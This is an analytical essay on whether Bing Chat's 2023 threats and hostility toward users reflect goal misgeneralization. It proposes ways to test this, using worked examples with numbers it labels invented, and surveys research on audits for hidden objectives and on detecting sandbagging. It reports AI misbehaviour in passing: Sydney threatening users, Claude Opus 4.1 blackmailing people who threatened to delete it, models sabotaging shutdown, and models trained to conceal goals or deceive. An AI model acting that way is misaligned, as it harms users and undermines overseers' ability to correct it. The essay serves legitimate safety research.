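An absence of known cases of goal misgeneralization in deployed chatbots would not be reassuring, because people can rarely look for them in the training evidence. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues sorted publicly reported chatbot failures from the point of view of the company deploying the chatbot, and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. That category is useful to the company, but it would cover the argument about *Avatar* whether the model had lost track of the date or had learned to defend its answers. "Jailbreak" and "persona failure" can also hide the cause, since the first describes what the user did and the second how the chatbot came across.

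Suppose that ten deployed failures were goal misgeneralization, and that each had a 5% chance of someone publishing enough about the training to prove it. The chance that none would reach the list is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the list would most likely be empty even though the problem was real. Hadshar suggests that identifying goal misgeneralization reliably may require better tools for examining models' internals.

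The case against adding doubtful examples is equally good. People can describe almost any striking misbehaviour as the competent pursuit of some goal, and hostile chatbots are more memorable than dull ones. Suppose another 190 failures had different causes, and outsiders wrongly classified a tenth of them as goal misgeneralization. Even if the list also included all ten real cases, only about a third of its 29 entries would be correct.

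The 2025 cases suggest that this risk is real. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's tone-matching both looked like signs of unintended goals, but each developer later found a fault in what it had rewarded or requested. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and such faults may be easier for developers to identify than goal misgeneralization. Still, anyone who had counted both as goal misgeneralization at the time would probably now have to remove them. A first case in a deployed system would also carry unusual weight, because people who cite Hadshar's review could no longer say that goal misgeneralization had appeared only in demonstrations.

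Recording doubtful cases separately, and noting what evidence each one lacks, would avoid both errors. Shah and colleagues did this with InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, and Bing Chat belongs in the same category for now.

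## What evidence would settle the question

Outsiders have Bing Chat's conversations but know very little about how Microsoft produced the model. *Model Incrimination* points out that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because harmless causes such as confusion can lead to the same actions. Four kinds of further evidence could help, in order of strength: records of the training, experiments on the original checkpoint, retraining without the suspected cause, and examination of the model's internal activity.

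The table gives the result each explanation predicts. Tone mirroring here means a habit of matching the tone of the text so far, and persona imitation means playing a character whose aims don't last from one conversation to the next. For goal misgeneralization, the table uses the candidate goal of never withdrawing a disputed claim, because that goal leads to the clearest predictions.

| Explanation | Training records | Experiments on the checkpoint | Retraining | Internal activity |
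|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified feedback | Examples contain edgy replies, or raters preferred them | Hostility appears in situations like those examples | Removing the edgy examples or ratings greatly reduces hostility | Fine-tuning strengthened traits such as sarcasm |
| Capability failure | Few long or confusing conversations | Hostility comes with mistakes on simple questions | Practice with such conversations reduces both | The model has lost track of the correct answer |
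| Tone mirroring | The tone rarely changes within a conversation | Hostility follows the tone, whatever the user disputes | Examples of staying calm under abuse reduce hostility | Activity follows the tone of the text |
| Persona imitation | Little that fixes the assistant's character | Hostility depends on the name and the kind of story | Examples that fix the character reduce hostility | Features for fictional villains become active |
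| Goal misgeneralization | Good replies, but few cases where the assistant was wrong | Hostility rises when a user disputes a claim and falls when the claim is safe | Removing suspect examples changes little, but adding well-handled disputes helps | The model still registers the correct answer while denying it |

### Training records

The training records are the most important evidence because no one could tell from a conversation whether a model had learned to defend its claims by training on edgy examples or on polite but narrow ones.

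Investigators would need the fine-tuning dialogues, any choices human raters made between answers, the raters' instructions, and the full system prompt with its example conversations. They would look for every case where a user disagreed with the assistant or provoked it. *AI Deception* (2025) lists keyword search, semantic search (which matches meaning instead of exact words) and clustering as ways to trace suspicious behaviour to the training data. A keyword search could find threats, but no particular words mark mild edginess, so finding it in Microsoft's examples would require a semantic search or a human reader.

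Suppose the count found disagreements in 20 of 10,000 training dialogues. In 19 of them the assistant is right and politely says so, and in the other it is wrong and admits it. The feedback would be correct, but an assistant following the rule "never withdraw a claim" would give the same reply as one pursuing the intended goal in 9,999 of the 10,000 dialogues, so training would have done very little to rule it out.

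RLHF usually involves a reward model, which learns from raters' choices to predict which answers people will prefer. If Microsoft used RLHF before February 2023, investigators could also use its reward model to score two replies: the ultimatum that Bing Chat sent the *Avatar* user and a calm correction of the date. If the ultimatum scored higher, the feedback was misspecified. If it scored much lower, the behaviour went against the feedback, as goal misgeneralization requires. The reward model might score quarrels inaccurately if its training data contained none, so people should also rate the two replies under the raters' original instructions.

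Without RLHF there would be no reward scores to examine, but investigators could compare how likely the model was to write the ultimatum before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning hardly changed the probability, the hostility probably came straight from pretraining. If fine-tuning on polite dialogues made the ultimatum more likely, the model generalized wrongly from them.

The records alone could rule out goal misgeneralization, but they couldn't establish it. Even if they showed that the feedback was correct and the conditions were unfamiliar, the model might have been confused or copying the tone of the conversation.

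### Experiments on the original checkpoint

To distinguish these possibilities, investigators could change one thing in the text the model receives and measure how often its behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When their system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the names had evidently misled the model.

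The same method works on system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues found that one model was willing to help an employee secretly avoid a safety review because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. With the original checkpoint, investigators could remove the instruction to be "engaging" from Sydney's rules, then the secret name, then each example conversation.

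Investigators would also need the search results from February 2023, because Bing Chat's replies to people such as von Hagen depended on what it found. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested that Microsoft publish the random seed for each conversation. With the seed and the same model and inputs, investigators could have reproduced an exchange exactly. Without seeds, they would have to run each conversation many times and compare how often the behaviour appeared.

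Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* is a good template for such a study. Earlier experiments had found that AI systems working on maths problems sometimes sabotaged a shutdown that would have interrupted them, which looked like self-preservation. The team separately varied the clarity of the instructions, the stakes and the conflict between goals. Once the team made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it, and it also complied when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did.

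One commenter objected that the model might still have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it, but given the explicit instruction more weight. The same objection applies to Microsoft's new instruction to end arguments, which could have stopped Sydney's outbursts without removing any goal behind them. An experiment on Bing Chat should therefore change what is at stake for the candidate goal without telling the model what to do.

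### A worked experiment with invented numbers

Suppose investigators have the checkpoint and want to know whether it had learned never to withdraw a disputed claim. They write 50 conversations in which the chatbot has given the wrong release date for a film, and they make eight versions of each by varying whether the conversation lasts three turns or 20, whether the user is polite or insulting, and whether the user's last message disputes the date or asks about something else. The chatbot's earlier replies are always calm, so that it has no hostility of its own to copy.

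The model then writes the next reply ten times for each version. This gives 500 replies in each of the eight conditions, and the investigators count those that threaten the user. The table shows the percentages we might expect under three of the explanations. All the numbers are invented.

| Conversation | User | Disputes the date? | Tone mirroring | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
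| Short | Polite | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | Polite | Yes | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Short | Insulting | No | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Short | Insulting | Yes | 21 | 3 | 23 |
| Long | Polite | No | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Long | Polite | Yes | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| Long | Insulting | No | 24 | 16 | 3 |
| Long | Insulting | Yes | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Averaging over the other conditions gives the effect of each change. If the model mirrors tone, insults raise the threat rate by 21 percentage points and a dispute raises it by 1. If long conversations confuse it, length adds 14 points, while insults and a dispute add 1 each. If it is defending its claims, a dispute adds 21 points, while insults and length add 1.5 each.

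The most useful comparison is between a polite user who disputes the date and an insulting user who doesn't. In real conversations, people who dispute a claim often also become irritated, and the conversation grows longer, so all three explanations predict more hostility. The published cases combine dispute, irritation and length in the same way.

With 500 replies, a threat rate of 21% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2 points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 20. With only 30 replies, the standard error would be about 7 points. Replies to the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so the investigators need 50 conversations rather than one repeated 500 times.

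When a user disputes the chatbot's claim, the message contains negative language as well as a challenge to the claim. *Why Did My Model Do That?* found that changing prompts and environments was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warned that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. The investigators should therefore add a version in which the user uses the same words to dispute a date printed in a newspaper. If the chatbot is defending its own claims, the threats should largely disappear in that version.

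*Why Did My Model Do That?* also describes a case similar to the *Avatar* argument. In one test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 deceived people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up for it. Bing Chat might likewise defend a date simply because the text attributes it to the chatbot. Under the behavioural definition, this could still be a misgeneralized goal if the model did it reliably.

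The investigators should also copy each conversation in which the model made a threat, and ask it in the copy which of two dates is later. If it nearly always answered correctly, confusion about dates would be a poor explanation for the threats.

Persona imitation could produce the same figures as goal misgeneralization if Sydney's name and rules led the model to play a proud machine. The investigators could check this by repeating the experiment with a different name and a plain description of the assistant. If a dispute then added only 3 points instead of 21, the hostility would depend mainly on the character. They could also test disputes about train times or recipes, since an aim that lasts across conversations should apply to those too.

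Misspecified feedback could produce the same figures. If Microsoft's training examples had shown the chatbot bullying users who corrected it, the model would respond to disputes as it does in the last column. Collecting more replies would not show which explanation is right, so the investigators would have to consult the training records.

### An easier way to reach the goal

Another test would give the model a harmless way to achieve its supposed goal. In the condition with a short conversation and a polite user who disputes the date, the user could add that they are happy to let the chatbot's answer stand and move on. A system that aimed to keep its claim could do so by accepting. If the rate of threats fell from 21% to 3% (these numbers are also invented), that would support the candidate goal. If it fell only to 18%, the model was probably continuing a quarrel rather than pursuing that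 goal.

A model that mirrors the user's tone might also make fewer threats after the offer, because the offer is friendly. A second version should therefore contain an equally friendly offer to move on once the chatbot corrects the date. A model defending its claim should make few threats after the first offer and many after the second, whereas a model that mirrors tone should respond similarly to both.

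The *Avatar* user accidentally ran an ambiguous version of this test by making a typo, after which Bing Chat refused to hear reasons for the very date it was defending. Bing Chat's rules also let it keep them secret harmlessly, by declining to discuss them. It threatened von Hagen anyway, which is slight further evidence against secrecy being its goal, though a polite refusal might not have discouraged another attempt.

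### The informal trial on LessWrong

In a simple experiment on the live chatbot, a LessWrong user told Bing Chat that an actor's name was dangerous to them, then provoked it. The person who proposed the experiment had included a sensible check. If Bing Chat gave the name before any provocation, it might have failed to understand the warning. If it gave the name only afterwards, that would suggest hostility. But the experiment had no comparison conversations with the provocation and without the warning, so the fact that Bing Chat never wrote the name is only weak evidence of restraint.

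Five conversations are also too few. If Bing Chat had written the name in 45% of such conversations, it would still have omitted it from all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). It also ended most of the five conversations, apparently through a feature Microsoft had introduced that day, so it had little opportunity to write the name later.

Even a large trial of this kind would not have settled whether Sydney's behaviour was goal misgeneralization, because writing the name would have harmed the user without protecting a rule or winning an argument. A model could therefore defend its claims very persistently and never write the name.

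### Retraining without the suspected cause

Experiments on a finished model can identify what triggers its behaviour, but retraining can test where the behaviour came from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test the effect of text about AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions for an AI assistant. On the main set of questions, the models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those trained on the filtered text.

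Each training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Microsoft could test most of the explanations for Bing Chat's behaviour with less computing by repeating only the fine-tuning, if it still has the pretrained model. It could leave out any edgy dialogues and see whether the hostility disappeared, or repeat the original fine-tuning with different random seeds. If some of the resulting models conceded disputed points and others didn't, that would show that the dialogues hadn't settled whether the model should concede, as goal misgeneralization requires.

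Adding good examples would be a less reliable way to find the cause. When Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%, much lower than filtering had achieved, even though the models had still read all the bad documents. Similarly, training on dialogues in which the assistant calmly admits its mistakes might correct Sydney's behaviour whatever had caused it.

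The effect of removing a cause can also depend on later training. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, they chose it less often than models trained on ordinary text. Microsoft would therefore have to repeat every later stage of training before comparing the results. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so the effects may differ in size in a system like Bing Chat.

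### Looking inside the model

Finding Sydney's goal directly in the model's internal activity would be the best evidence on whether the model was an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. But on the broader definition, this is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because current tools are poor at identifying causes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. They asked an AI system to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. The system predicted no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. One tool's outputs stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that did have an effect.

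These tools only read internal activity, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that alter it. One such method, adding or subtracting a persona vector, can provide causal evidence. If subtracting a "hostile character" direction stopped the threats but Bing Chat still refused to correct the date, the hostility and the refusal would be at least partly separate problems.

The model's activations could also provide evidence if the training records no longer exist. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. Comparing Bing Chat's model before and after fine-tuning might therefore show what kind of dialogues Microsoft used. But its fine-tuning probably covered a mixture of tasks, and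 identifying a subject such as film times is easier than finding out whether the assistant in those dialogues admitted its mistakes.

### What audits of hidden objectives have found

To test how well investigators can find a hidden goal, Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a model in 2025 to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. Teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could observe only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately performing below their abilities.

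Sheshadri and colleagues compared levels of access more systematically. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best method, which used another AI model to write many openings for the examined model to continue as plain text, raised the figure to 58%. That method requires more control than a chat window offers, but no access to the model's internals.

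Tools that examined or altered a model's internals never did better than the best methods that didn't. They helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but they often made results worse with models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. The investigator also had trouble using good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as conversations continued, and summaries described this escalation directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

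In one of the 14 behaviours, the model secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it, which resembles a goal Sydney may have had. The investigator reliably detected this behaviour through ordinary chat. If Bing Chat consistently pursued users' affection, a few hundred conversations with the checkpoint would probably reveal it.

These audits are easier than an investigation of Bing Chat in an important way, because researchers had planted a behaviour in every model. An investigator who looks for a hidden goal in Sydney might find a plausible one even if the model had none.

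### Lost models and later imitations

Outsiders don't know whether the original checkpoint survives. Microsoft removed their last way to access it in August 2024, and even a surviving copy would be hard to use without the full system prompt and the old search results. The fine-tuning dialogues may have survived, since they take up much less space than a large model and a company could reuse them, but outsiders don't know whether they did.

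A newer model can't simply replace the checkpoint, because newer models were trained on text about Sydney. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that its base version, which has had only pretraining, could write as Sydney and rant about Kevin Roose. According to Roose's account in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024), quoted by Longreads, the model was asked how it felt about him these days and wrote several bitter paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

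Llama had no connection with Microsoft or Bing, but *Llama Llama-3-405B?* reports that the model's knowledge extended to the end of 2023, so its training text covered the months when newspapers and forums were full of Sydney's conversations. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Branwen adds that such a large model memorizes text efficiently, and that the base version hadn't had the fine-tuning that would mask the character. The model could therefore reproduce Sydney's grudge without being trained as Bing Chat was.

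Branwen also expected later models to learn more about Sydney from images, because many of the original conversations survive as screenshots. He thought Sydney-like behaviour in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot might already have come from the published chats. Similar threats from a newer Microsoft chatbot would therefore be poor evidence that the original fault had persisted.

A better substitute would be a model whose training text ends before November 2022, when the first known complaint about Sydney appeared. Researchers could also filter later text, as Tice and colleagues did when they removed discussion of AI. They could then fine-tune such a model on polite dialogues with few disputes and see whether it became hostile when users corrected it. If it did, goal misgeneralization would be a more credible explanation of Sydney, but the experiment couldn't show that Microsoft's dialogues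 were also polite and had few disputes.

Microsoft could provide much of the missing evidence without releasing a model. It could publish how many of its fine-tuning dialogues contained a disagreement, how the assistant in them replied when it was wrong, and what Microsoft told any human raters to prefer. Someone would have to read the dialogues and the raters' instructions, if they still exist, and count the disagreements.
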